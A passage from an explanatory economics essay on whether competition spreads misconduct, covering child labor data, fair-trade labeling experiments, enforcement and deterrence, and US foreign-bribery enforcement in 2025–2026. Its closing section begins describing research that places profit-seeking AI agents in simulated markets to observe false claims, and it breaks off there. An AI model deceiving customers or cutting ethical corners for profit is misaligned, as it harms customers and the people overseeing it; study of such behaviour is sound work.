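*Child Labour* (2025), a joint report by the United Nations agencies for labor (ILO) and children (UNICEF), has the latest worldwide estimates. An estimated 137.6 million children aged 5 to 17, or 7.8% of that age group, were in child labor in 2024, down from 245.5 million, or 16%, in 2000. These figures leave out light work by older children and ordinary household chores. The number rose during part of this period, from 151.6 million in 2016 to 160 million in 2020.

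Child labor is far more common in poor countries. In low-income countries 23.5% of children are in child labor, compared with 0.7% in high-income ones. The regional trends also mostly fit the income explanation:

| Region | Output per person, 2000 | Output per person, 2024 | Children in child labor, 2008 | Children in child labor, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | $6,200 | $16,900 | 13.3% | 3.1% |
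| Latin America and the Caribbean | $15,400 | $19,500 | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $3,200 | $4,400 | 25.3% | 21.5% |

Income does not fully explain child labor rates. Latin America is richer than Asia but has a higher rate. Asia's rate fell from 5.6% to 3.1% between 2020 and 2024, probably too fast for income growth alone to explain. The surveys behind the estimates represent only about 60% of the world's children, according to the International Cocoa Initiative's *Summary of the Child Labour Global Estimates 2024*, so some of that fall may reflect better data. The ILO and UNICEF also stress schooling, welfare payments and peace. In countries affected by conflict, 21% of children are in child labor.

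*Changing Patterns of Child Labour around the World since 1950* found that child labor was strongly tied to household income, but that each further rise in average income reduced it by less. National wealth has made child labor rare in high-income countries, but roughly 1.5 million children there are still in it, an estimate obtained by subtracting the figures for poor and middle-income countries from the world total.

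### Families who need less and owners who will pay more

Edmonds said in an interview for *Research changes ideas about children and work* that child labor "seems to be almost entirely about poverty" in every setting he had studied. If so, the decline in child labor supports Shleifer's prediction more than his reason for it, that richer people will pay more for ethical conduct.

Higher incomes could end child labor among the shoemakers without changing anyone's scruples. If parents earned enough to keep their children at home, workshops would have to offer children higher wages, until a pair of shoes made by children cost $20 to produce, the same as any other pair. Even an owner who cared only about profit would then have no reason to hire children, and his rivals would have no cheaper practice to copy.

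The case would be different if child labor remained as cheap as before, and the owners, their customers or the town's voters decided to pay the extra $2 a pair for adult labor. This is the willingness to pay that Shleifer has in mind. Competitive pressure would remain, because any owner who went back to hiring children would still save $2 a pair.

Most of the evidence concerns parents' decisions about their own children's work. In Vietnam in 1993, 26% of children aged 6 to 15 worked in agriculture, but fewer than 3% worked for wages outside their household. Worldwide, agriculture accounts for 61% of child labor, most of it on family farms, while industry, which includes factories, mines and building sites, accounts for 13%. A farmer who takes his daughter out of the rice field is, in a sense, an owner who gives up cheap labor for ethical reasons, but he does it for his own child. The theory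 depends on owners being willing to give up money for other people's children, and a parent's willingness to do so for his own is weak evidence of that.

Evidence that people will pay more to protect strangers as they become richer is much weaker. The experiments with richer shoppers gave conflicting results. Even in the United States, one of the richest countries in the world, New York's garages passed dirty cars, and companies under pressure from imports paid a smaller share of their profits in tax. Both practices might have been more common if Americans had been poorer, but neither study tested this.

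Rising incomes are also unusually likely to reduce child labor, because the practice needs the cooperation of families who would rather avoid it. An importer who bribes a customs officer, by contrast, needs only the officer's consent, and as the economy grows he may import more and save more with each bribe. Higher official salaries might make some officers more reluctant to risk their jobs, but the treasury, which loses the revenue, can't refuse to take part as a parent can by keeping a child at home.

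### Whether moral views change too

Shleifer takes his claim about moral views from the economist Benjamin Friedman. In Shleifer's account, Friedman shows that as societies become richer, beliefs that favor one's own group give way to a universal ethics of cooperation and inclusion. Shleifer adds that such norms are more likely to match what is efficient.

As incomes rise, moral views may change in two ways that could affect the spread of misconduct. If shoppers in a rich country come to care about children abroad as much as about those nearby, they may become willing to pay for shoes made by adults. People may also stop condemning some practices, as most have with lending at interest. Unethical conduct then becomes rarer only because fewer kinds of conduct count as unethical. That may be progress, but it doesn't protect anyone from the practices that people still condemn.

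A decline in child labor may also change people's moral views about it. Basu and Van report that Albert Hirschman, the historian of the gentle-commerce thesis, suggested that people's moral sense depends partly on what they are used to. If children stop working for long enough, for whatever reason, parents may come to find child labor unacceptable and refuse it even when money is short. Richer societies would then have stricter views about child labor because they have less of it.

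If higher incomes had already changed the moral views of the Vietnamese families whose spending fell, those families should have kept their children out of work as they became poorer. Instead, child labor generally increased among them. This evidence is limited because there were few such families and five years is a short time for a custom to change.

### How long it takes and whom it misses

At the average pace since 2000, the share of the world's children in child labor halves about every 23 years. If that pace continued, the share would fall below 1% in the 2090s. The pace since 2020 has been faster, but the ILO and UNICEF calculate that it would have to be 11 times faster still to end child labor by 2030, and four times faster to end it by 2060.

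Whether rising incomes reverse the effect depends largely on how fast they grow. At Vietnam's growth rate in the 1990s, average income doubles in about 11 years. In sub-Saharan Africa, output per person has grown by about 1.3% a year since 2000, and at that rate doubling takes more than 50 years. The share of children in child labor there fell between 2008 and 2024, but the number rose from 65.1 million to 86.6 million because the population grew. Even where growth is fast, a ten-year-old worker will be an adult before incomes double, and a shoemaker who loses $10,000 a year by refusing to hire children is unlikely to stay in business that long.

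Some people can also gain nothing from economic growth. NBER reports that child labor rose in Vietnam's cities, where families had to pay more for rice but had none to sell. The policy that took children out of the fields made some urban families poorer, even though the country's economy was growing quickly.

Basu and Van assume that business owners keep all the profits and that working families live on wages alone, so growth reduces child labor only if it raises what parents earn. If a new machine doubles profits but leaves wages at $3 a day, every child in the example still has to work. In a reply also titled *The Economics of Child Labor*, Swinnerton and Rogers argue that the luxury and substitution axioms are not enough to produce child labor in a fairly productive economy, and that the distribution of income matters too. In the example, if the wage falls by the same amount with each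 extra worker, employers make $450 a day in profit when the children work. Divided equally among the families, that profit would add $4.50 to the parent's $3, giving each family $7.50 a day without the child's wage, well above the $4 it needs.

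## Whether customers will pay for ethical conduct

Growth alone does not help a shoemaker who employs adults while her rivals hire children and charge $19 a pair. Her customers can protect her by paying more for her shoes, but only if the extra money covers what her rivals save and if customers can tell which workshops employ children.

### How large the premium has to be

A pair costs $20 to make with adult labor and $18 with child labor. If rivals charge $19, a workshop that employs adults needs a premium of at least $1 to stay open. At $20 its owner would earn nothing, while hiring children would earn her $10,000 a year. She earns as much as her rivals only if she can charge $21 and still sell 10,000 pairs. A premium of a little over $1 may be enough for an owner with strong scruples, but an owner who cares only about profit needs $2.

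Now suppose that a fifth of the town's customers will pay the extra $2 and the rest won't. The town buys 100,000 pairs a year, so 20,000 of them sell for $21, which is enough to support two workshops. The other eight hire children and charge $19. Every owner earns $10,000, and none would earn more by switching. If a third workshop switched to adult labor, for example, the three would share 20,000 sales and earn about $6,700 each. The two workshops that employ adults are safe from competition, but child labor continues in the cheaper part of the market.

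*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) describes a laboratory market in Switzerland where sellers could use a cheap method that harmed third parties or a more expensive one that reduced the harm. Buyers bought both kinds of product, and the responsible kind sold at a higher price.

A customer who pays the premium may also achieve less than she expects. When she stops buying shoes made by children, their price falls slightly and someone else buys a few more. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024) show in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* that this response weakens a caring customer's reason to buy less, so even people who take full account of the harm buy too much of the harmful product. The customer's version of the replacement excuse is therefore partly true. In Dewatripont and Tirole's example, a household buys its electricity from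 a hydroelectric dam, but the dam's capacity is fixed, so other customers have to use dirtier power.

### What shoppers do in stores

In a 1999 survey, 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if someone certified that it did not come from a sweatshop. But they didn't have to spend the money, and few people like to tell an interviewer that they don't care. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira contrast such answers with actual spending. In 2011, Americans spent less than $5 per person on goods with the Fair Trade label, which guarantees farmers a minimum price and prohibits child labor and forced labor.

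Researchers tested the Fair Trade label in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. For four weeks, half the stores put the label on the bins of two popular coffees, while the other half used a similar label that showed only the supplier's brand. The stores then swapped labels. With prices unchanged, the Fair Trade label raised sales of the coffees by about 10%.

In a second experiment, both coffees carried a Fair Trade label throughout. Stores took turns charging an extra $1 a pound, with a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of a French roast held steady when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99. Sales of a cheaper blend fell by more than 30% when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99, and some of its buyers apparently switched to an unlabeled coffee that still cost $10.99.

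The French roast result is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a true fall in sales of about 13%. Even that would be small, since the chain's ordinary discounts suggest that a $1 increase without the label would have cut sales by about a third. The $1 was also several times the premium that farmers received, about 20 cents a pound. Certification adds so little to the cost of a bag of coffee that most large American retailers charged no more for Fair Trade coffee than for similar coffee. The shoemakers' $2 saving would be harder to match with a higher price, because it is about 10% of the price. French roast buyers accepted an increase of 8%, but many buyers of the blend refused one of 9%.

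Experiments with labor standards have found a similar division. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015), in *The Socially Conscious Consumer?*, tested signs in 111 Banana Republic outlet stores. Some stores displayed signs about the company's commitment to fair and safe working conditions, some had signs about fashion, and some had no sign. The sign about working conditions raised sales of a $130 linen suit by about 14%, though the true effect could be anywhere from 2% to 26%. It had no clear effect on sales of $18 yoga pants or $12 T-shirts. Prices stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether customers would have paid more for the labeled suit.

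The experiment that found the largest premiums is also the weakest. *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, by Hiscox and Smyth, reports a 2005 experiment in which an upmarket home-furnishings store in Manhattan put up signs saying that one brand of candles and one of towels were made under fair labor conditions. The signs alone raised sales by roughly 10%, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. When the store also raised the price by 20%, sales were 26% above normal for the candles and 32% for the towels. Customers may have found the claim more believable at a higher price or taken the price as a sign of quality. Hiscox and Smyth could not tell which, because the store did not raise the price of any unlabeled brand. They also describe an earlier test with socks in a Michigan department store, where about a quarter of buyers chose the pair labeled "Good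 Working Conditions" when it cost more than an identical unlabeled pair.

More recent research also suggests that only some customers will pay. Boman, Kataria and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical trade-offs in fast fashion*, asked a sample of Swedes to choose between T-shirts that differed in price, working conditions and environmental impact. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Consumers want to avoid the worst in fast fashion*, most would not pay for standards higher than the law requires, although some groups would. People tend to appear more generous in hypothetical choices like these than they are, so the majority's unwillingness is probably real.

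*Do Consumers Care About ESG?* (Meier, Servaes and colleagues, 2023) used barcode data from stores to study actual sales. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) Firms with better environmental and social ratings sold more, especially in counties with higher incomes and more Democrats. The link with income fits Shleifer's expectation that richer people will pay more for ethical conduct, but higher sales don't show that customers paid higher prices. In the coffee experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues found no consistent difference in price sensitivity between richer and poorer neighborhoods.

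### Labels that customers cannot check

A customer can see a shoe's color before she buys it and learn how long it lasts by wearing it, but she never learns who stitched it. Economists call such a feature a *credence attribute*. An AI agent shopping for her would have the same difficulty learning who stitched the shoe. A workshop that hires children can claim to employ only adults, charge $21 a pair instead of $19, and make $3 instead of $1. If customers then stop believing such claims, honest workshops lose their premium and have to compete at $19.

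An independent certifier can solve the problem if its inspections are reliable. The organizations behind the Fair Trade label inspect producers, examine contracts and track goods from the farm to the shop. Even with reliable inspections, a premium of exactly $2 gives the shoemakers no reason to be honest. An honest workshop with a label earns $10,000 a year, the same as a workshop that openly hires children, so a shoemaker who cheats and loses the label is no worse off than if she had been honest.

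With a premium of $3, an honest workshop would earn $20,000 a year. A workshop that cheated would earn $40,000 a year until it was caught and $10,000 a year afterward. An owner who expected to be caught within a year would earn more in the long run by staying honest. The less often inspectors come, the larger the premium has to be to keep workshops honest.

The signs in the labor experiments rested on much weaker evidence. Banana Republic's parent company, Gap, audited the factories against its own code of conduct, but no outside body vouched for the sign. The Manhattan store relied on letters from the manufacturers. The makers of the unlabeled candles and towels had sent similar letters, and the choice of which brand to label was arbitrary. When the labeled towels went on sale at a higher price, sales of the unlabeled ones fell by about a quarter, so customers who wanted to reward good conduct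 bought less from a manufacturer that claimed to meet the same standards.

Independent auditors can also be too lenient. If factories choose and pay their auditors, an auditor could lose a client by failing a factory, much as New York's garages could lose a customer by failing a car. And an accurate label shows only that a producer followed the rules, which may not have made anyone better off. Hainmueller and colleagues reviewed research on whether Fair Trade helped farmers and found mostly case studies and comparisons that did not account for differences between the farmers who joined and those who didn't.

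Customers may not reward a firm for a more informative label, either. A "carbon neutral" label can mean that a firm cut its own emissions or that it paid for cuts elsewhere. Ozdemir Oluk asked 1,339 British tea consumers to choose between products and found no sign that they would pay more for a label that disclosed the share of each. If consumers make the same choices when they shop, a firm that cuts its own emissions has little to gain by saying so on the label.

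### Campaigns against famous brands

A campaign can work even if customers won't pay extra for ethical conduct, as long as it threatens the profit a firm already makes. The shoemaker with a well-known name could make $40,000 a year with adult labor or $60,000 with child labor. If protesters could persuade more than a third of her customers to leave when she hired children, she would earn more by employing adults. An unknown workshop that would lose $10,000 a year with adult labor would have no reason to hire adults even if a boycott took away every customer, because closing would cost the owner less.

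This is why Shleifer thought protests could stop Nike, which earned rents from its brand, from using child labor, even through subcontractors. He did not expect a subcontractor in a poor country to survive if it alone gave up child labor and waited for public opinion to change. Customers can also punish a well-known firm more easily, since they can't boycott a workshop they have never heard of. Meier and colleagues found that bad news about a firm's environmental or social conduct reduced its sales.

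In the 1990s, activists campaigned against factory conditions at Western brands' suppliers in poor countries. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compared wages in Indonesia before and after the campaigns at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the regions and industries that activists had targeted, including districts with plants that supplied Nike, Reebok and Adidas. The campaigns led to large wage increases. An earlier version, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), estimated that the campaigns and a higher minimum wage together raised unskilled workers' real wages at targeted plants by 50%.

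Harrison and Scorse found that the campaigns had no significant effect on employment, but profits and investment fell at the targeted firms, and smaller plants became more likely to close. The earlier version of the paper concluded that surviving plants hired enough workers to offset the jobs lost in closures, but that the campaigns probably encouraged some plants to leave Indonesia. The fall in profits suggests that the brands did not pay their suppliers enough to cover the higher wages. Some of the cost then fell on firms with little or no rent, and the closures among smaller plants are what the break-even constraint would predict.

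The study is good evidence that campaigns can improve pay in factories that supply famous brands. It provides less evidence about child labor, and none about workshops that make unbranded shoes for local markets.

### Workers and business partners

The economist Robert Frank argues that responsible firms can survive competition partly through advantages that don't depend on customers. Some people will accept lower pay to work for a firm they respect, and business partners prefer to deal with someone they trust. Suppose a pair of shoes costs $20 to make, including $10 in adult wages, and workers will accept 10% less in a workshop that doesn't employ children. The cost then falls to $19, and the workshop can break even at the market price. If its leather supplier also trusts the owner enough not to require expensive guarantees, she may make a profit.

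The argument probably works better for well-paid professionals than for shoemakers. Workers who can barely feed their families can't afford to give up a tenth of their wages, and parents who need a child's earnings may prefer the workshop that hires children. Business partners also base their trust on conduct they can see and have reason to care about. An importer who bribes customs officers may still pay his suppliers on time and have their full trust.

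### Cleaner cars

If customers care about ethical conduct, stronger competition can give firms more reason to please them. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, explain why with a model of two firms that sell equally polluting products. Suppose the firms are carmakers, and one of them could earn $100 million by developing a cleaner car that customers will pay more for. Without that car, each firm would earn $50 million if competition were weak and nothing if it were intense. The cleaner car would therefore add $50 million to its maker's profit under weak competition and $100 million under intense competition. If customers don't care about pollution, it would add nothing, however intense the competition.

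Aghion and colleagues used patents from 7,060 firms in the car industry to test whether firms develop cleaner technology when people in their markets care more about the environment. They compared 1998–2002 with 2008–2012, counting patents for electric and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for combustion engines as dirty. They measured attitudes with surveys in 25 countries, which asked people whether they would pay higher taxes or prices, or give up income, to protect the environment. When attitudes in a firm's markets became greener by one standard deviation, its clean patents grew by 16% more than its dirty ones. Competition by itself made almost no difference, but where it was one standard deviation stronger than average, the effect of greener attitudes was 20%.

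Aghion and colleagues estimate that plausible increases in both green attitudes and competition would shift innovation toward clean technology as much as a 17% rise in fuel prices would. Nearly all of that effect comes from attitudes. But during the period they studied, people in most of the countries became less willing to pay to protect the environment, and clean technology's share of patents still rose by 35 percentage points. Higher fuel prices account for more than half of that increase. Competition also makes cars cheaper, so people buy more of them, and pollution may not fall even if the technology is cleaner.

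These results do not contradict Shleifer's remark that most people want cheaper shoes and do not care who makes them, since competition helped only where customers cared. Car buyers can also see whether a car has an electric motor, and they save on fuel if it does. Customers who pay $2 more for shoes made by adults instead of children get the same shoes, and have to trust the shoemaker about who made them.

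## Whether enforcement stops the spread

A law against child labor can protect a scrupulous shoemaker even if none of her customers cares who made their shoes. If all ten workshops stop hiring children, her rivals lose the cost advantage they would keep if a campaign persuaded only her to stop. But the law protects her only if the other nine owners obey it. Each would still save $20,000 a year by disobeying, and the first to do so could take customers from nine rivals with higher costs.

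### How large a fine has to be

An owner who cares only about money obeys the law if breaking it would cost her more, on average, than it saves:

chance of detection × penalty > saving

If employing children saves a shoemaker $20,000 a year and she has a 5% chance of being caught each year, the fine has to exceed $400,000 to deter her. She earns $10,000 a year selling at $19, so that fine would be 40 years' income. If everything she owns is worth $50,000, a court can't collect more than that, and her expected loss is at most $2,500 a year. Inspectors would then have to catch more than 40% of offenders each year to deter her. An AI-run firm with few assets could pose the same problem.

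Weaker enforcement can still help owners with scruples. Suppose fines cost each workshop that hires children an average of $10,000 a year, or $1 a pair. If those workshops raise their price from $19 to $20 to cover the fines, a workshop that employs only adults can break even. An owner who cares only about profit would still hire children, because even after the fines she would earn $10,000 a year more than if she hired adults. But a scrupulous owner could keep her workshop open without hiring children.

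Honest owners can also make detection more likely. A shoemaker who obeys the law has a reason to report a rival who doesn't, because she loses sales to him, and she knows the trade well enough to suspect a price that is too low.

### Firms with little to lose

Competition can weaken a penalty's effect even if the law stays the same. *Competitive Vices* (Branco and Villas-Boas, 2015) models firms that can spend money on following the rules. This spending raises the cost of each unit but makes the firm less likely to be caught and lose its profits. In the model, firms spend less on following the rules when competition is stronger.

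The shoemakers illustrate one reason for this. Suppose inspectors take a year's profit from any owner they catch employing children. An owner who earns a good living within the law has more to lose than one who barely breaks even. The table shows how high the chance of being caught must be for an owner who cares only about money to obey the law.

| Price of a pair | Profit with adult labor | Profit with child labor, if not caught | Chance of detection needed |
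|---|---|---|---|
| $24.00 (well-known name) | $40,000 | $60,000 | 33% |
| $21.00 | $10,000 | $30,000 | 67% |
| $20.20 | $2,000 | $22,000 | 91% |
| $20.00 | Nothing | $20,000 | 100% |

For a similar reason, the financial adviser in Thanassoulis's model cheats more when her markup shrinks. Branco and Villas-Boas conclude that governments should monitor firms more closely where competition is stronger, and that less than perfect competition is best for society. They also find that stricter rules can make firms comply more but produce less, so customers may bear part of the cost.

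A government can avoid some of this problem with penalties that don't depend on the offender's profits, such as prison sentences. It can also put pressure on a richer firm further along the supply chain. For example, the American Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 bars manufacturers from shipping goods across state lines that come from a workplace that has recently used illegal child labor. This gives a well-known brand waiting for a delivery a reason to check on a subcontractor whose profits are too small for a fine to matter.

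### Bans on child labor

In 1864 Parliament gave the Staffordshire potters the law they wanted by extending the Factory Acts, which had mainly covered textile mills, to the potteries. Marx reports in *Capital* that the cost of making earthenware did not rise, despite predictions that it would. Manufacturers adopted better methods, including drying stoves that used less fuel, and exports grew. Marx had an interest in showing that employers exaggerate, but his example suggests that a rule can cost less than firms expect, because it pushes all of them to look for other savings.

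Parliament restricted children's work in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819, but it left enforcement largely to local magistrates, and many mill owners ignored the limits. The Factory Act of 1833 created a professional inspectorate, though with only four inspectors for the whole country.

Child labor was falling anyway in many places that banned it, which makes the effect of the bans hard to measure. Carolyn Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, studied American states that set a minimum age for factory work between 1880 and 1910. She tested whether employment fell more among children just below the minimum age than among those just above it, compared with the same ages in states without such a law, and found that the laws contributed little to the decline. Later laws seem to have had more effect. Adriana Lleras-Muney (2002), in *Were Compulsory Attendance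 and Child Labor Laws Effective?*, found that laws requiring children to spend another year in school before they could work increased their education by about 5% between 1915 and 1939.

American states had a problem like the potters', since a state that restricted child labor could lose business to states that did not. In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in goods from factories that employed young children. Two years later, in *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban and rejected the argument that Congress could act to protect stricter states from unfair competition. Congress did not pass a lasting national law until 1938, by which time far fewer children worked in factories.

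Basu and Van's model suggests why the timing of a ban matters. In the town that could settle either with or without child labor, a ban would raise the adult wage from $3 to $5. Parents would then earn more than the $4 a family needs, so they would keep their children at home even if inspectors stopped coming. In the poorer version of the town, a ban would raise the adult wage only to $3.50. Every family would be 50 cents short and want to send its child to work secretly, so the government would have to keep enforcing the ban as long as the town stayed poor.

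A weakly enforced ban can increase child labor. Suppose a parent earns $3 a day, the family needs $4, and each of its two children could earn $1. One child works and the other goes to school. Then the government bans child labor but seldom inspects. Employers still hire children but pay them 40 cents a day less to cover the risk of a fine. The parent and one child now earn only $3.60, so the second child has to work too. With strict enforcement, no employer would hire either child, but the family would have only $3 a day unless adult wages rose.

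*Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2020) examines India's 1986 ban on employing children under 14 in certain occupations and industries, which exempted family workshops. Employment surveys from before and after the ban show that children's wages fell relative to those of workers above the age limit. Children became more likely to work if they had a brother or sister young enough for the ban to apply, as one would expect if families were making up for lost wages. School enrollment fell, and affected families ate less well and owned less. The comparison assumes that, without the ban, outcomes for children just above and below the age limit would have changed in similar ways. Because the ban left many kinds of work legal, the study is weak evidence about what a broad, well-enforced ban would do.

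Weak enforcement is common. Eric Edmonds and Maheshwor Shrestha (2012), in *The Impact of Minimum Age of Employment Regulation on Child Labor and Schooling*, studied 59 mostly low-income countries. If governments enforced their minimum working ages, paid work should become much more common once children reach the legal age. Edmonds and Shrestha found little sign of this.

These results support Shleifer's view that a government fighting cost-cutting competition "is likely to lose", even if its intentions are good, which he thinks is far from universal. Rich countries have largely won this fight in factories, but this only partly contradicts him, since he also expects regulation to work better in richer countries. Moehling's results suggest that the early American laws arrived while child labor was already declining for other reasons. But a law can still matter after most families no longer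 need their children to work. It keeps the remaining employers who would hire children from undercutting the rest, and there are then few enough of them for inspectors to pursue.

### Auditors whom the polluters did not choose

Governments in poorer countries need to enforce some rules before incomes rise. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that they can detect violations better by changing who pays the auditors. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a client.

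*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 plants, run with the state's regulator. About half the plants kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers checked some of the auditors' measurements by repeating them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

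Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

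The plants with independent auditors then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, but it tended to reserve these penalties for extreme violations. Accurate reports made the penalties a credible threat to the worst polluters.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or the bonus. It does show that a regulator can get much better information from the auditors it already has. Increasing inspections may achieve less than improving audits. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of some plants. Inspectors found more violations, but average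 pollution did not clearly fall. Many of the additional violations were too small to bring a serious penalty. Under the deterrence condition, a higher chance of detection achieves little if the penalty is close to zero.

### Bribery and rival countries

When competitors are in different countries, no single government can bind them all. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 makes it a crime for American companies, and foreign companies listed on American exchanges, to bribe foreign officials for business. For the next two decades, American firms often competed with firms whose own governments tolerated such bribes. Germany let companies deduct them from their taxable income. Some of these bribes reduced a firm's tax or customs bill, which is called corruption "with theft", and others won contracts. Either kind could take business from a firm that refused to pay.

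The OECD, an organization made up mostly of rich countries, tried to put competitors under the same rule with its *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997). Members must make foreign bribery a crime, with penalties that include prison for individuals and confiscation of the proceeds or an equivalent fine. The preamble describes bribery as distorting international competition and makes equivalent measures in every member country an essential purpose.

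The negotiators seem to have worried, as the potters did, that only some competitors would consent. Under Article 15, the convention would take effect when five of the ten largest exporters had ratified it, provided they together accounted for at least 60% of the ten countries' exports. No five could reach 60% without the United States, which accounted for almost 20%. If too few had ratified by the end of 1998, a fallback allowed willing countries to start before the threshold was met.

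The convention leaves prosecution to each government, which may face much the same temptation as a shoemaker. If every other country prosecutes bribery, one that doesn't helps its exporters win contracts. Article 5 therefore forbids governments to let "considerations of national economic interest" influence investigations and prosecutions. Members review one another's enforcement, but no common prosecutor can step in when a member does nothing.

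According to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026), the 47 countries in the convention's working group account for over two-thirds of world exports. China and India have not joined, and enforcement among the members has been uneven. In a review of the United States, the OECD (2025) said that American agencies lead the group in enforcement.

A company can also profit from bribery for a long time before anyone punishes it. In October 2026, a former executive of a Swiss security-printing company's Brazilian subsidiary pleaded guilty to an American bribery charge, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). Prosecutors said the scheme involved more than $14 million in bribes to a tax official, who helped the subsidiary obtain and keep contracts. One contract, worth about $1.4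 billion, was awarded in 2008, 18 years before the plea. The bribes equaled about 1% of that contract's value.

### The American pause and what followed

On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered a 180-day halt to new FCPA investigations and prosecutions while the attorney general wrote new guidelines. The White House's *Executive Order 14209* (2025) allowed exceptions for individual cases. Trump argued that excessive enforcement punished Americans for "routine business practices in other nations" and harmed the country's competitiveness. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025), the White House complained of an "uneven playing field" and counted 26 enforcement actions in 2024 and an average of 36 a year over the previous decade.

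This is the competitive pressure that Shleifer describes, except that a government is responding to it on behalf of its firms. The complaint has some basis, since Chinese and Indian companies are outside the convention and many members enforce it less than the United States did. But Article 5 rules out this kind of consideration. If every government reasoned this way, each would stop prosecuting because the others might, and companies would face the same pressure to bribe as before the convention.

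It is less clear that enforcement had mainly hurt American companies. A 2019 report commissioned by the French government accused the United States of using the FCPA as a weapon against European companies (Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues, *FCPA Enforcement*, 2026). Axios warned in *Who benefits from the White House pause on fighting corruption* (2025) that the pause could put law-abiding companies at a disadvantage when they compete for government contracts. An American company that wants to refuse to pay a bribe also loses an excuse if the official asking for it thinks the United States won't prosecute.

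The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025), issued on June 9, 2025, ended the general halt and partly accepted this objection. The department acknowledged that companies that bribe put law-abiding competitors at a serious disadvantage, and that the largest FCPA cases had overwhelmingly been against foreign companies. Prosecutors now have to consider whether the bribery:

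- has links to drug cartels or other international criminal organizations
- deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete
- threatens national security, for example by involving ports or critical minerals
- is serious, rather than a routine practice or a small courtesy

Prosecutors should also consider whether a foreign government is willing and able to prosecute. A senior official must approve each new case. The guidelines do not exempt American companies, but prosecutors have less reason to act when an American company that pays a bribe has only foreign competitors than when the bribe harms an American competitor. The pressure on the honest competitor is the same in both cases.

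Enforcement resumed at a much lower level. In 2025 the department settled with two companies and indicted a third, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) reports the fewest corporate settlements in many years and notes that the department also ended several earlier agreements ahead of schedule. One was with Stericycle, a medical waste company that had agreed in 2022 to pay more than $84 million over a scheme involving roughly $10.5 million in bribes in Latin America. By the deterrence condition, even a penalty that large would not deter a scheme that brought in $10 million if the chance of detection was below about 12%, and fewer investigations make detection less likely.

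The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the FCPA in civil cases, had brought no new FCPA actions in 2026 by mid-July, according to Arnold & Porter's summer edition. In May the Justice Department asked a judge to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani, whom it had accused in 2024 of involvement in a $265 million bribery scheme. According to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026), the judge ordered the department to justify its request, and the department replied that India could handle the matter better. The department did make a three-year agreement with Scoular, a Nebraska agricultural company, over FCPA violations, and began hiring to replace prosecutors who had left. During the autumn it continued to pursue individuals, often over conduct many years old.

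In November 2026 the department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a 2023 law that makes it a crime for foreign officials to demand or accept bribes. The FCPA covers only those who pay. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) describes the charges against a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta. Prosecutors allege that she took bribes from a Tennessee company that arranged consular appointments, and gave its clients priority. The company charged each client about $300 for its services and the bribe. The department had not publicly charged the company or its staff. If companies come to expect such leniency, they may be more willing to report officials who demand bribes, but also more willing to pay.

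Foreign bribery remained illegal during the pause. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge under the FCPA's bribery provisions, so a company that paid a bribe in 2025 could still face prosecution under the next president. Other governments have been strengthening their laws. In April 2026 the European Union adopted common definitions of corruption offenses and minimum standards for penalties, and Germany introduced a bill to raise the maximum corporate fine for a manager's intentional offense from €10 million to €40 million. In May, British prosecutors reached a settlement with the defense company Ultra Electronics over alleged bribery in Oman and Algeria, their first corporate settlement of this kind since 2021.

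The United States has also begun to penalize a country for weak enforcement. In July 2026 it imposed a 25% tariff on imports from Brazil, in part because, it said, Brazil does too little to combat bribery. Such a tariff could make it expensive for a government to tolerate bribery by its exporters. But it also affects Brazilian companies that have never paid a bribe, so a company can't avoid it by refusing to pay bribes.

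## How AI agents behave when they compete for money

An AI agent that runs a shop may be told to make money and may have to compete with rivals for customers. Researchers have begun to put such agents into simulated markets, where the researchers can read every message and often know which claims are false. These simulations largely avoid the problem of hidden misconduct in studies of real firms, but the researchers have to invent the payoffs.

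### Cheaper answers and worse ones

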